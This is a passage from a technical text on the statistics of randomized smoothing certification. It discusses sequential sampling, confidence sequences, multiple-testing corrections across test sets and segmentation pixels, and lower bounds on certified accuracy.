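1. Fix $r$ and the stage sizes, for example 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws. Guess the class from a separate small batch, as in CERTIFY.
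2. Draw the fresh noisy copies for the current stage and compute a lower confidence bound on the vote share at level $\alpha/s$. If the resulting radius is at least $r$, certify the input at $r$ and stop.
3. Otherwise compute an upper confidence bound. If even this gives a radius below $r$, abstain and stop.
4. If neither bound settles the matter, go on to the next stage. Abstain after the last one.

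A certificate can be false only if the interval fails in at least one stage. If each of the four stages has a failure probability of at most 0.00025, the union bound limits the probability of a false certificate to 0.001. The upper bound in step 3 has its own error probability, $\beta$, which doesn't count towards $\alpha$ because stopping too early can lose a certificate but can't create a false one.

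The last stage uses 120,000 draws instead of 100,000 to make up for the stricter level. The largest possible radius, which requires a unanimous vote, is then about the same as with 100,000 draws at $\alpha=0.001$.

On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.25$ and $r=0.25$, Horváth and colleagues settled 75 percent of inputs with the first 100 draws and another 16 percent in the second stage. The last stage was needed for 3 percent, and the average number of draws fell by a factor of 20. At $r=0.75$ the factor was about 6. The early stages help less at this larger radius because even 1,000 unanimous votes at level 0.00025 give a radius of only 0.60. The first two stages can therefore end in abstention but not in a certificate.

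Another way to save draws is to choose the sample size for each input after a small initial sample. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) use 1,000 draws to find a rough range for the vote share. They then use this range to look up the smallest sample size that keeps the expected loss of radius below a limit such as 0.05. On 500 ImageNet images with $\sigma=1$, this cut computing time from 962 to 250 minutes.

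Their algorithm then counts the first 1,000 votes again in the final bound, which it computes at the full $\alpha$. Because the sample size depends on those votes, the final count is no longer binomial. The average sample was about 26,000 draws, so the error probability probably exceeds $\alpha$ only slightly. Using the first 1,000 votes only to choose the class and the sample size would restore the proof and require few extra draws.

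### Confidence sequences

Planned stages still require a last stage, and an input that remains undecided there gets no further chance. A confidence sequence removes this limit. It gives a bound after every draw, and all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Writing $L_t$ for the lower bound after $t$ draws and $q$ for the true share of the guessed class, the requirement is

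$$\Pr\big[L_t\le q\ \text{ for every } t\ge 1\big]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

For ordinary bounds, "for every $t$" would stand outside the probability, so the guarantee would cover each bound separately but not all of them together. With a confidence sequence, we can check the bound after each draw, stop for any reason, continue after a disappointing result, and even use the highest bound so far. Voráček gives two constructions of confidence sequences for randomized smoothing.

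#### Checking at powers of two

One construction applies the union bound to an endless series of checks. We compute a new bound only when the number of draws reaches $2^k$, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, and compute it at level

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)} .$$

Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$, these levels add up to exactly $\alpha$. Between checks, the latest bound stays in force.

The level falls slowly, from $\alpha/110$ at 1,024 draws to $\alpha/306$ at 131,072 draws. If 90 percent of 131,072 votes go to the guessed class and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.630, compared with 0.633 for a single planned run of that size.

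Checking after every draw would spread $\alpha$ over many more bounds and make each of them weaker. With doubling, there are only about $\log_2 t$ checks in the first $t$ draws, and the latest bound always rests on more than half of the votes so far. The width of the resulting intervals shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)+\log\log t}{t}},$$

which is the best possible rate for a confidence sequence. The factor of two isn't essential. In the experiments, Voráček let the sample grow by only 10 percent between checks and adjusted the levels to match.

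#### Betting against candidate vote shares

The other construction tests each possible vote share $p$ with an imaginary betting game. Before each draw, a gambler divides all of their money between a bet that $f$ returns the guessed class and a bet that it doesn't. A winning bet on the guessed class pays $1/p$ times the stake, and a winning bet against it pays $1/(1-p)$ times the stake. If the true share is $p$, the game is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays the same however they bet. If the true share is different, a gambler who bets well will grow rich.

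By Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair game with one unit of money and can't go into debt has a chance of at most $1/a$ of *ever* reaching $a$ units, however long they play. With $\alpha=0.001$, we rule out a share $p$ as soon as the wealth in its game reaches 1,000. The chance that we ever rule out the true share is therefore at most 0.001.

Let $x_i$ be 1 if draw $i$ gives the guessed class and 0 otherwise. The gambler puts a fraction $\hat q_i=(H_{i-1}+\tfrac12)/i$ of the money on the guessed class, where $H_{i-1}$ is the number of earlier votes for it. The added half prevents the gambler from staking everything on one outcome. After $t$ draws the wealth is

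$$W_t(p)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(\frac{\hat q_i}{p}\right)^{x_i}\left(\frac{1-\hat q_i}{1-p}\right)^{1-x_i}.$$

There is a game for every $p$ between 0 and 1, but the bets don't depend on $p$, so a program needs to record only one series of bets. The values of $p$ that remain form an interval, and a binary search finds its endpoints.

Suppose every vote goes to the guessed class, and we want to show that its share is above one half. A single planned run at $\alpha=0.001$ needs 10 draws. Betting needs 13, because $W_{13}(0.5)$ is about 1,270 while $W_{12}(0.5)$ is about 660. Checking at powers of two needs 16. The last two methods take a few more draws, but we don't have to know beforehand how many we will need.

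#### Measured savings

Voráček compared these methods with the staged procedure on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, measuring the average number of draws needed to decide whether an input could be certified at a given radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Union-bound sequence | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting sequence | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

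The staged method needed 1.7 to 3.7 times as many draws as betting, but the size of this gap depends on the network. When Voráček repeated the experiment with a retrained network, the staged method averaged 4,150, 2,266 and 4,760 draws and betting averaged 2,206, 1,665 and 3,932, a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.9. Betting also beat the union-bound sequence in most of these comparisons, though its intervals shrink slightly more slowly in theory.

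All of these averages are far below the usual 100,000 draws because deciding whether an input reaches a given radius is easier than estimating the vote share precisely. Deciding whether an input reaches radius 0.5 takes few draws if its true radius is 0.1 or 1.5. Narrowing the interval for the vote share to a width of 0.01 took about 200,000 draws on average with betting.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

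A small $\sigma$ suits some inputs and a large one suits others, so it can make sense to certify an input at several noise levels and keep the largest radius. If the $k$ levels are fixed in advance, running each at $\alpha/k$ keeps the probability that any interval fails to at most $\alpha$. But this correction doesn't make the radius valid for a system that also picks the noise level with the largest radius for each input.

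Each $\sigma$ defines a different smoothed classifier. Suppose that at an image $x$ the classifier with $\sigma=1$ predicts "dog" with radius 1.5, and the one with $\sigma=0.25$ predicts "dog" with radius 0.3. The system reports the result with the larger radius, which is "dog" with radius 1.5. At another image $x'$, at distance 1 from $x$, the first classifier still predicts "dog", with radius 0.5, but the second predicts "wolf" with radius 0.6, so the system answers "wolf". Each of the four certificates is correct for its own classifier, yet the system's answer changed well inside the radius it reported at $x$. No choice of $\alpha$ prevents this. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises this concern about earlier methods whose noise depends on the input, since the radius theorem requires the same smoothed classifier at the original and the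 perturbed input.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* certifies the choice of noise level as well as the predicted class. A second smoothed classifier, whose classes are the candidate noise levels, chooses $\sigma$ for each input. CERTIFY computes a radius $R_\sigma$ within which this choice stays the same. A separate run at the chosen $\sigma$ then gives a radius $R_c$ for the predicted class. Within the smaller of the two radii, neither the noise level nor the prediction changes. Each run has a failure probability of at most $\alpha/2$, so by the union bound the probability that either fails is at most $\alpha$, even if their noise samples are dependent.

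This takes about 60 percent more computation at inference than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than with earlier input-dependent methods, by a relative 15.6 percent at radius 0.5 and 20 percent at radius 0.75. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) instead arranges several smoothed classifiers in a cascade and uses the one with the largest noise level that doesn't abstain. A certificate for the cascade also has to show that the noisier classifiers keep abstaining throughout the ball.

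### Bounding several classes at once

Even a single batch of votes can involve several bounds. Instead of counting all votes outside the top class as one rival's, the full theorem uses the runner-up's true share, $p_B$:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

This radius is larger when the remaining votes are spread over several classes, and it can be positive even if $p_A$ is below one half. But it requires an upper bound on $p_B$ as well as a lower bound on $p_A$, and both bounds must hold simultaneously.

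Researchers disagree about how finely to divide $\alpha$. The cautious choice is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of $c$ classes a level of $\alpha/c$. Voráček divides $\alpha$ only between the top class and the rival with the most votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that this violates the Bonferroni correction because it makes invalid assumptions about how the confidence intervals depend on one another.

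If the same votes also choose the top class, the chance that one of the two bounds fails can exceed $\alpha$. Splitting $\alpha$ equally between the bounds is sound when a separate batch chooses the top class. The true runner-up is unknown but fixed. The rival with the most votes has at least as many as the true runner-up, so its upper bound, which is the one reported, is at least as high. The reported bound is therefore too low only if the true runner-up's own bound is too low, which has probability at most $\alpha/2$. The top class's bound also fails with probability at most $\alpha/2$, so by the union bound the chance that either fails is at most $\alpha$, however the two bounds depend on each other.

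The effect on the radius depends on how the votes are split among the classes. The following radii are for 10,000 draws, $\sigma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.001$ and a separate batch for choosing the class.

| Votes | Top class only, $\alpha$ | Two bounds, $\alpha/2$ each | 1,000 classes, $\alpha/1000$ each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 for one class | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| 6,000, and 4,000 for one rival | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
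| 6,000, and 2,000 for each of two rivals | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4,500, and 500 for each of eleven rivals | abstains | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The runner-up bound is worthwhile when the top class has a modest share of the votes and several rivals divide the rest. When the vote is nearly unanimous or there is only one rival, the bound helps little or not at all, and dividing $\alpha$ slightly reduces the radius. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that its runner-up bound helped more at larger $\sigma$, which is consistent with this because more noise tends to scatter the votes.

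Feng and colleagues try ten ways of dividing $\alpha$ on the same votes and keep the largest radius, which is another case of keeping the best of several tries. The failure probability is at most $1.9\alpha$, not $10\alpha$, because the ten pairs of bounds are nested. The lower bound on the top class is never higher than its value at level $\alpha$, and the upper bound on the rivals is never lower than its value at level $0.9\alpha$, so the failure probabilities at these two levels add up to at most $1.9\alpha$. Fixing the division beforehand would bring the limit back to $\alpha$.

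Delattre and colleagues group classes so that the Bonferroni correction splits $\alpha$ among fewer bounds. They use a first batch of draws to pick out the top class and its main rivals, then put the remaining classes into one group. This usually leaves three to five groups, so on ImageNet each bound gets at least $\alpha/5$ instead of $\alpha/1000$. With 10,000 draws, the top-class bound did better at low noise and the full Bonferroni correction did better at high noise, while grouping came close to the better of the two. Since their first batch is separate, the argument above would allow $\alpha/2$ here too. The choice matters less as the sample grows. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, found that the Bonferroni correction gave lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than a tighter joint bound when samples were small, but that the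 gap closed with larger samples.

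## Certifying a whole test set

Researchers usually certify hundreds or thousands of inputs and report one figure for the whole set. Each run of CERTIFY has its own chance of an interval failure, and these chances add up across inputs much as they do across repeated tries on one input. Whether we need to correct for this depends on what we claim about the set.

### How failures add up across inputs

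If we certify $m$ inputs at level $\alpha$, the expected number of interval failures is at most $m\alpha$. If the runs use independent noise, the chance of at least one failure is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^m$.

With $\alpha=0.001$ and 500 inputs, the expected number of interval failures is at most 0.5, and the chance of at least one is at most 39 percent. With 10,000 inputs, these limits rise to 10 failures and 99.995 percent. Cohen and colleagues used sets of these sizes, with 500 images for ImageNet and the full test set of 10,000 for CIFAR-10. Among 10,000 results, at least one lower bound almost certainly exceeds the true vote share, although the radius computed from it may still be correct.

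The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one certificate in a set is false. Delattre and colleagues point out that careless multiple testing has produced many false findings in several sciences, and they see the same risk in certification. But only some claims about a test set require controlling this rate.

| Claim | Correction needed |
|---|---|
| The certificate for an image chosen before the run is true | None |
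| About 49 percent of the test set is certified | Subtract a few images |
| Every certificate in the set is true | Control the family-wise error rate |
| The certificate with the largest radius is true | Control the family-wise error rate |
| Nearly all certificates at some rarely reached radius are true | Limit the false share among those issued |

The certificate for an image chosen beforehand has a failure probability of at most $\alpha$, however many other images we certify. This bound may not hold for an image we pick because of its large radius, since an interval failure increases the radius and so makes the image more likely to be picked.

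### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each of the $m$ certifications at level $\alpha/m$. It works even if the failures depend on one another.

For 10,000 inputs and an overall level of 0.001, the level per input is one in ten million. The radius shrinks slowly as $\alpha$ falls, because $\alpha$ affects it only through its logarithm. Voráček notes that the width of a confidence interval is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/n}$. The following figures are for 100,000 draws and the same overall level.

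| Inputs in the set | Level per input | Largest possible radius | Radius for 90,000 votes, $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-3}$ | 3.81σ | 0.632 |
| 500 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 3.65σ | 0.628 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 3.60σ | 0.627 |

An ordinary certificate thus loses less than 1 percent of its radius. The largest possible radius falls by about 6 percent, but we could restore it by drawing more noise samples. After a unanimous vote the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so keeping the same bound when $\alpha$ drops from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$ requires $7/3$ as many draws, or about 233,000. Cohen and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ on ImageNet and found that certified accuracy changed little.

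The certificate for one input may already split its error budget among several bounds. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, for example, gives one third of its budget to the upper bounds on the competing classes and splits that third equally among them. To cover a test set of $m$ inputs, we would have to divide each bound's level by $m$ as well.

The Holm correction is less strict, but we must fix a target radius $r$ in advance. For each input, we test whether the vote share exceeds the threshold $\tau=\Phi(r/\sigma)$. The p-value is the probability that an input with a vote share of exactly $\tau$ would get at least as many votes as we counted.

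1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on up to $\alpha$.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is too large. Certify the inputs before it at radius $r$, and abstain on the rest.

To see why this works, suppose that $m_0$ inputs have vote shares too low for a certificate at $r$, and consider the first of these that the procedure certifies. The inputs certified before it all have high enough vote shares, so there are at most $m-m_0$ of them, and the level at this point is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The procedure can therefore make a mistake only if one of the $m_0$ inputs has a p-value of at most $\alpha/m_0$. Each has such a p-value with probability at most $\alpha/m_0$, so by the union bound the probability of any mistake is at most $\alpha$.

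Holm certifies every input that Bonferroni would certify at the same radius, and sometimes more. If 9,000 of 10,000 inputs have already passed, the next is tested at level $\alpha/1{,}000$ instead of $\alpha/10{,}000$. Only the logarithm of the level matters, so the gain is usually small.

### Many certificates for one image

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Certifying its output means certifying each pixel, so multiple testing is a serious problem even within a single image. The traffic scenes in the Cityscapes dataset have 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so at $\alpha=0.001$ per pixel, one image could produce about 2,100 interval failures on average.

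Treating the labelling of the whole image as a single class would avoid the multiple tests. But a change in any one pixel would then change the class, so with two million pixels no complete labelling is likely to receive more than half of the votes.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the pixels separately with a procedure called SegCertify. They fix a threshold $\tau$, guess each pixel's class from a small first batch of noisy images, and use a second batch to test whether that class has a vote share above $\tau$. Pixels that pass the test after a Holm or Bonferroni correction get a certificate with radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, and the procedure abstains on the others. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every certificate in the image is true.

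Fischer and colleagues used only 100 noisy images in the second batch. At $\tau=0.75$ and $\alpha=0.001$, a pixel tested alone would need 89 of the 100 votes to pass. With a Bonferroni correction for two million pixels, it would need 98. The procedure can still certify most of a typical image because most pixels get nearly unanimous votes. On Cityscapes at full resolution, with $\sigma=0.25$, 88 percent of pixels were correct and certified at radius 0.17. The base model labelled 91 percent correctly, but without a guarantee.

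Replacing Holm with Bonferroni raised the abstention rate by at most about 0.3 percentage points in most Cityscapes settings, and by 1.7 points in the worst one. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Holm is usually preferable because the calculation adds only about 0.1 seconds per image.

Both corrections remain valid even though all the pixels share the same noisy images, because neither proof assumes independence. But the guarantee covers only one image at a time. Fischer and colleagues evaluated 100 images per dataset, so the chance that at least one contains a false certificate can be close to 10 percent. A guarantee for all 100 together would require dividing $\alpha$ by a further factor of 100. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also uses Bonferroni to keep the overall error probability for an image's components at $\alpha$.

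#### Allowing a few errors

For many purposes, one false certificate among two million pixels does no harm. Fischer and colleagues therefore also consider an error budget, which limits the probability of $k$ or more false certificates to $\alpha$. The simplest way is to test each of $N$ pixels at level $k\alpha/N$. The expected number of false certificates is then at most $k\alpha$. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches $k$ by its average divided by $k$, so the probability of $k$ or more false certificates is at most $k\alpha/k=\alpha$.

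If $k$ is 1 percent of the pixels, the level is $0.01\alpha$ for any image size. In the example above, a pixel would then need 93 votes instead of 98. Fischer and colleagues used a more efficient procedure similar to Holm's. In their simulations with a million components, allowing even a single error greatly increased the number of certificates.

#### Counting the labels that survive one attack

An attacker who alters an image has to use the same perturbation against every pixel's label. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to bound how many labels can change at once. When smoothing the labels in one region, the method adds less noise to that region and more to distant parts of the image. Labels in different regions are then sensitive to different parts of the input, so an attacker has to divide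 a limited perturbation among them. An optimization program computes the minimum number of labels guaranteed to stay unchanged.

This program treats the certificates for all the labels as true, so they must hold simultaneously. Schuchardt and colleagues ensure this with a Bonferroni correction. They also suggest a version of the Holm correction that sorts the $N$ labels by vote count and computes a lower bound for the highest count at level $\alpha/N$, for the next at $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on down to the lowest at $\alpha$.

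Holm's proof does not cover this version, because the thresholds now depend on the votes. Suppose there are two labels, with true vote shares of 0.99 and 0.6. The first practically always gets more votes, so its bound has level $\alpha/2$ and the other's has level $\alpha$. The chance that at least one bound fails can reach about $1.5\alpha$. With ten labels whose shares are far enough apart that their order by votes is practically always the same, the levels add up to $2.9\alpha$. Computing all the bounds at level $\alpha/N$ avoids the problem.

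### A lower bound on certified accuracy

A few false certificates change a paper's certified accuracy only slightly. If a paper certifies 245 of 500 test inputs, it reports 49 percent, and if two of those certificates are false, the correct figure is 48.6 percent. Cohen and colleagues report the uncorrected figure and call it *approximate* certified accuracy. Other papers still do the same. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), for example, computes its certified test error from a separate radius for each input.

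#### Theorem 6

In Theorem 6, Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. For a fixed radius $r$, a test input is good if $g$ classifies it correctly and keeps that prediction everywhere within $r$ of the input, and bad otherwise. Of the $m$ test inputs, $m_{\text{good}}$ are good and $m_{\text{bad}}$ are bad. The true certified accuracy is $m_{\text{good}}/m$, but we observe only $Y$, the number of inputs for which CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius of at least $r$.

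Some of the $Y$ inputs may be bad, and we write $Y_{\text{bad}}$ for their number. A bad input can enter the count only through an interval failure, which has probability at most $\alpha$. With independent noise for each input, $Y_{\text{bad}}$ is therefore a sum of $m_{\text{bad}}$ independent variables, each equal to 0 or 1, with a mean of at most $\alpha m_{\text{bad}}$ and a variance of at most $\alpha(1-\alpha)m_{\text{bad}}$. Write $\lambda$ for the natural logarithm of $1/\rho$. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far such a sum can exceed its mean, gives

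$$Y_{\text{bad}}\ \le\ \alpha m_{\text{bad}}+\sqrt{2\lambda\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{bad}}}+\frac{\lambda}{3}$$

with probability at least $1-\rho$. The remaining $Y-Y_{\text{bad}}$ inputs are all good, so $m_{\text{good}}\ge Y-Y_{\text{bad}}$. We don't know $m_{\text{bad}}$, but we can replace it with $m-m_{\text{good}}$ in the first term and with the larger number $m$ under the square root. Solving for $m_{\text{good}}$ gives the theorem, which Cohen and colleagues state as a share by dividing both sides by $m$:

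$$m_{\text{good}}\ \ge\ \frac{Y-\alpha m-\sqrt{2\lambda\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,m}-\lambda/3}{1-\alpha}.$$

For the ImageNet result, $m=500$ and $Y=245$. With $\alpha=\rho=0.001$, the three terms subtract 0.5, 2.6 and 2.3 images. This leaves 239.6, and dividing by 0.999 gives 239.8. The number of good images is a whole number, so it is at least 240, or 48.0 percent.

Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected curves for this classifier and called the difference negligible. That is reasonable for a figure of 49 percent, but the correction subtracts nearly the same number of images at every radius. If only 10 of the 500 images reached some large radius, the theorem would guarantee 5.

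#### Subtracting a number of interval failures

A simpler bound starts from the total number of interval failures, $N$. With independent noise, $N$ is no more likely to be large than a binomial count with $m$ trials and success probability $\alpha$. Let $k$ be the smallest number for which

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(m,\alpha)>k\big]\le\rho .$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\rho$, at most $k$ intervals fail. A certificate can be false only if its interval fails, so at least $Y-k$ of the counted inputs are good.

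For 500 inputs and $\alpha=\rho=0.001$, $k$ is 4, because the chance of more than three failures can be as high as 0.0017, which exceeds $\rho$, while the chance of more than four is at most 0.0002. The bound is therefore 241 images, or 48.2 percent.

Because $N$ does not depend on the radius, this bound holds at every radius at once. Theorem 6 holds only at one radius fixed in advance, so reporting seven radii requires using $\rho/7$ for each, which lowers the guarantee at radius 0.5 to 47.8 percent. The bound on interval failures also applies to any group of certificates we select after seeing the results. For example, there are still at most four false certificates among the images of dogs, or among the images with the largest radii.

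For a single radius and a large test set, however, Theorem 6 can give a higher guarantee than the simpler bound. Suppose 6,100 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are certified at radius 0.25, which matches the 61 percent that Cohen and colleagues report. The simpler bound now has $k = 21$ and guarantees 6,079 images. Theorem 6 guarantees 6,083 because it allows for failures only on bad inputs rather than on all inputs.

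Using the exact binomial distribution for the bad inputs improves on both bounds. For each possible value of $m_{\text{good}}$, we compute the probability that $m-m_{\text{good}}$ bad inputs would produce at least $Y-m_{\text{good}}$ failures, and we rule the value out if this probability is at most $\rho$. The smallest remaining value is a valid lower bound on $m_{\text{good}}$ at a single radius.

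| Test set | Certified | Theorem 6 | Subtracting $k$ | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 500 images | 245 | 240 | 241 | 242 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | 6,100 | 6,083 | 6,079 | 6,089 |
| Holds at all radii at once | | no | yes | no |

The choice of method changes the result by at most 0.4 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. All three bounds apply only to the fixed set of test images, and drawing conclusions about new images requires a separate argument about how the test images were chosen.

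### False certificates among those issued

Setting $\alpha=0.001$ limits the expected number of false certificates to one per thousand runs, counting runs that don't lead to a certificate. The fraction of issued certificates that are false can be higher, because at a large radius most runs may not lead to a certificate.

Suppose we try to certify 10,000 inputs at a large radius and succeed for only 50. If 40 inputs are correctly certified and the other 9,960 have vote shares just below the threshold, we should expect about 10 false certificates. These make up 20 percent of the certificates issued, even though every run satisfied its guarantee. Similarly, a medical test for a rare disease can produce many false alarms relative to the number of real cases, even if its false alarm rate among healthy people is low.

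The ratio matters less when certificates are common. With 6,100 certificates from 10,000 inputs, ten false ones would be 0.16 percent.

The example with 50 certificates is also very unlikely in practice, because nearly all the inputs would have to lie almost exactly at the threshold. Voráček observes that the chance of wrongly refusing a certificate falls exponentially with the number of draws when the vote share is not close to the threshold. The chance of wrongly granting one falls just as quickly. One example is a test with 100,000 draws and a target radius of 0.641 at $\sigma=0.5$, which corresponds to a vote share of 0.9.

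| True vote share | Radius it allows | Chance of a certificate at 0.641 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.641 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.899 | 0.638 | about 2 in 100,000 |
| 0.898 | 0.635 | about 1 in 10 million |

Only inputs whose radii are within a few thousandths of the target radius contribute noticeably to the number of failures. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with $\sigma=0.5$, Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 43 percent at radius 0.5 and 32 percent at radius 0.75. If the radii in between are spread evenly, only about a dozen of the 10,000 images have radii between 0.638 and 0.641. The expected number of unjustified certificates at 0.641 is then below 0.01, not 10.

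This estimate applies to a target radius that we fix before the run. If each certificate instead gives the largest radius its own votes allow, there is no common threshold that the inputs can be far from. About one lower bound in a thousand then exceeds the true vote share, usually by very little.

The estimate also depends on how the vote shares are distributed, which $\alpha$ doesn't control. Anyone who needs a guarantee can run CERTIFY with a smaller $\alpha$. At $\alpha=10^{-6}$, 10,000 runs produce at most 0.01 false certificates on average, or 0.02 percent of 50.

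Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false certificates among those issued. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\gamma/m$, then certifies the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is at most $\gamma$. With $m=10{,}000$ inputs and $\gamma=0.05$, issuing 50 certificates requires 50 p-values of at most 0.00025.

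Fischer and colleagues mention this kind of control but leave it aside as more relaxed than certified robustness. It limits the expected share of errors, although they describe it as limiting the expected *number*. Readers of a list of certificates at a radius that few inputs reach often want to know this share.

### Sharing noise between inputs

Generating fresh noise for every input takes time, so a program may draw one batch of noise and add it to all the test images. Resetting the random seed before each image has the same effect. If nobody chose the images with knowledge of the noise, each certificate still has a failure probability of at most $\alpha$. The expected number of failures for $m$ images is still at most $m\alpha$, because expectations add even when the failures are dependent.

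However, the failures may now occur together. In the extreme case of 10,000 nearly identical images, one unlucky batch of noise affects all of them, so all 10,000 intervals fail with probability 0.001 and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is still 10, and the chance of at least one is only 0.1 percent, but a failure would invalidate all the results.

Theorem 6 and both binomial bounds require independent noise, so they don't apply here. Markov's inequality still applies, and it bounds the probability of $k$ or more failures by $m\alpha/k$. With 10,000 inputs and $\alpha=0.001$, the probability of 200 or more failures is at most 5 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would require $k$ to be 10,000, the whole test set, so the bound is useless at that level.

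Lowering $\alpha$ helps here too. At $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the chance of 10 or more failures among 10,000 inputs is at most 0.1 percent, however strongly the failures depend on one another. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections also remain valid with shared noise. Real test images differ from one another much more than those in the extreme example, so their failures are probably much less closely linked. Without fresh noise, though, we would have to show this separately.

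### Choosing the noise level on the test set

Cohen and colleagues summarize their ImageNet results by giving the certified accuracy at the best noise level for each radius: 49 percent at radius 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$, 37 percent at radius 1 with $\sigma=0.5$, and 12 percent at radius 3 with $\sigma=1$. No single classifier achieves all three figures. The one with $\sigma=0.25$ can't return a radius above 0.95, and the one with $\sigma=1$ classifies only 44 percent of images correctly without an attack, compared with 67 percent at $\sigma=0.25$. Anyone who deploys a system has to choose one of these classifiers and accept its certified accuracy at every radius.

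Choosing the best of several results on the same test set also introduces a bias. With three noise levels, we can correct the part due to certification noise by using $\rho/3$ for each level. On 500 images, we still subtract four, because the chance of more than four interval failures is already below $0.001/3$.

The choice of images is a larger source of error, and neither $\alpha$ nor $\rho$ covers it. A certified accuracy of 37 percent on 500 randomly chosen images has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If three classifiers had the same certified accuracy on the whole population of images, and their sampling errors were independent, the highest of their three measured accuracies would be about 1.8 points too high on average. Classifiers tested on the same images tend to score too high or too low together, so the real bias is smaller.

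The ranking can also be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers with $\sigma=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$ both reached 22 percent certified accuracy at radius 1, and the classifiers with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$ were only one percentage point apart at radius 0.5. We can avoid the bias by choosing $\sigma$ on separate validation images and then certifying the test set with only the chosen classifier.

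## Counting abstentions in reported results

A test-set result depends on how we count the inputs for which a procedure gives no answer. CERTIFY, which returns a class and a radius, can abstain, and so can PREDICT, which estimates only the class and takes less compute. Some systems also discard individual noisy copies before counting the votes. The output shows when CERTIFY or PREDICT abstains, but it usually doesn't show discarded votes, and a radius computed without them can be wrong however small $\alpha$ is.

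### The PREDICT procedure

Cohen and colleagues use PREDICT when they need the smoothed classifier's class at $x$ but not a radius.

1. Draw $n$ noisy copies of $x$ and count the votes of $f$ for each class.
2. Take the two highest counts, $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Compute the probability that $n_A+n_B$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as $n_A$ to $n_B$. If it is at most $\alpha$, return the class with $n_A$ votes. Otherwise abstain.

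On any input $x$, PREDICT returns a wrong class, one other than $g(x)$, with probability at most $\alpha$. When there are only two classes, the wrong class has a vote share of at most one half, so its count is no more likely to reach a given threshold than the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses. PREDICT returns the wrong class only if its count reaches a threshold that the number of heads would reach with probability at most $\alpha/2$.

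With many classes, any of the wrong ones could win, so a bound of $\alpha/2$ for each is not enough. We can instead separate the two things that must happen. Writing $\hat c$ for the class with the most votes,

$$\Pr[\text{wrong class returned}]=\Pr[\hat c\neq g(x)]\cdot\Pr[\text{test passed}\mid\hat c\neq g(x)].$$

Suppose a wrong class $j$ gets the most votes. Among the votes for $j$ or $g(x)$, each goes to $j$ with probability at most one half, yet $j$ has at least half of them. A fair coin would give $j$ that share about half the time. To pass the test, $j$ needs a count that a fair coin would reach with probability at most $\alpha/2$. Given that $j$ came first, the chance of passing is therefore at most $(\alpha/2)/(1/2)=\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues take this step from a theorem by Hung and Fithian, which also covers ties and cases where a third class is the runner-up.

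The other factor, the chance that a wrong class comes first, is often small. With 100 noisy copies and class shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the wrong class comes first in about one run in 50, so PREDICT returns it in at most about 2 runs in 100,000.

PREDICT compares the top class only with the runner-up, whereas CERTIFY requires the top class to have more than half of all votes. If the top class has a share of 0.45 and eleven other classes have 0.05 each, PREDICT returns a class almost every time, even with 100 copies, and CERTIFY always abstains. Such images may explain why, on ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$, PREDICT returned the right class for 69 percent of images and CERTIFY for 67 percent, the figure Cohen and colleagues call the standard accuracy of $g$.

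### Sample size and the abstention rate

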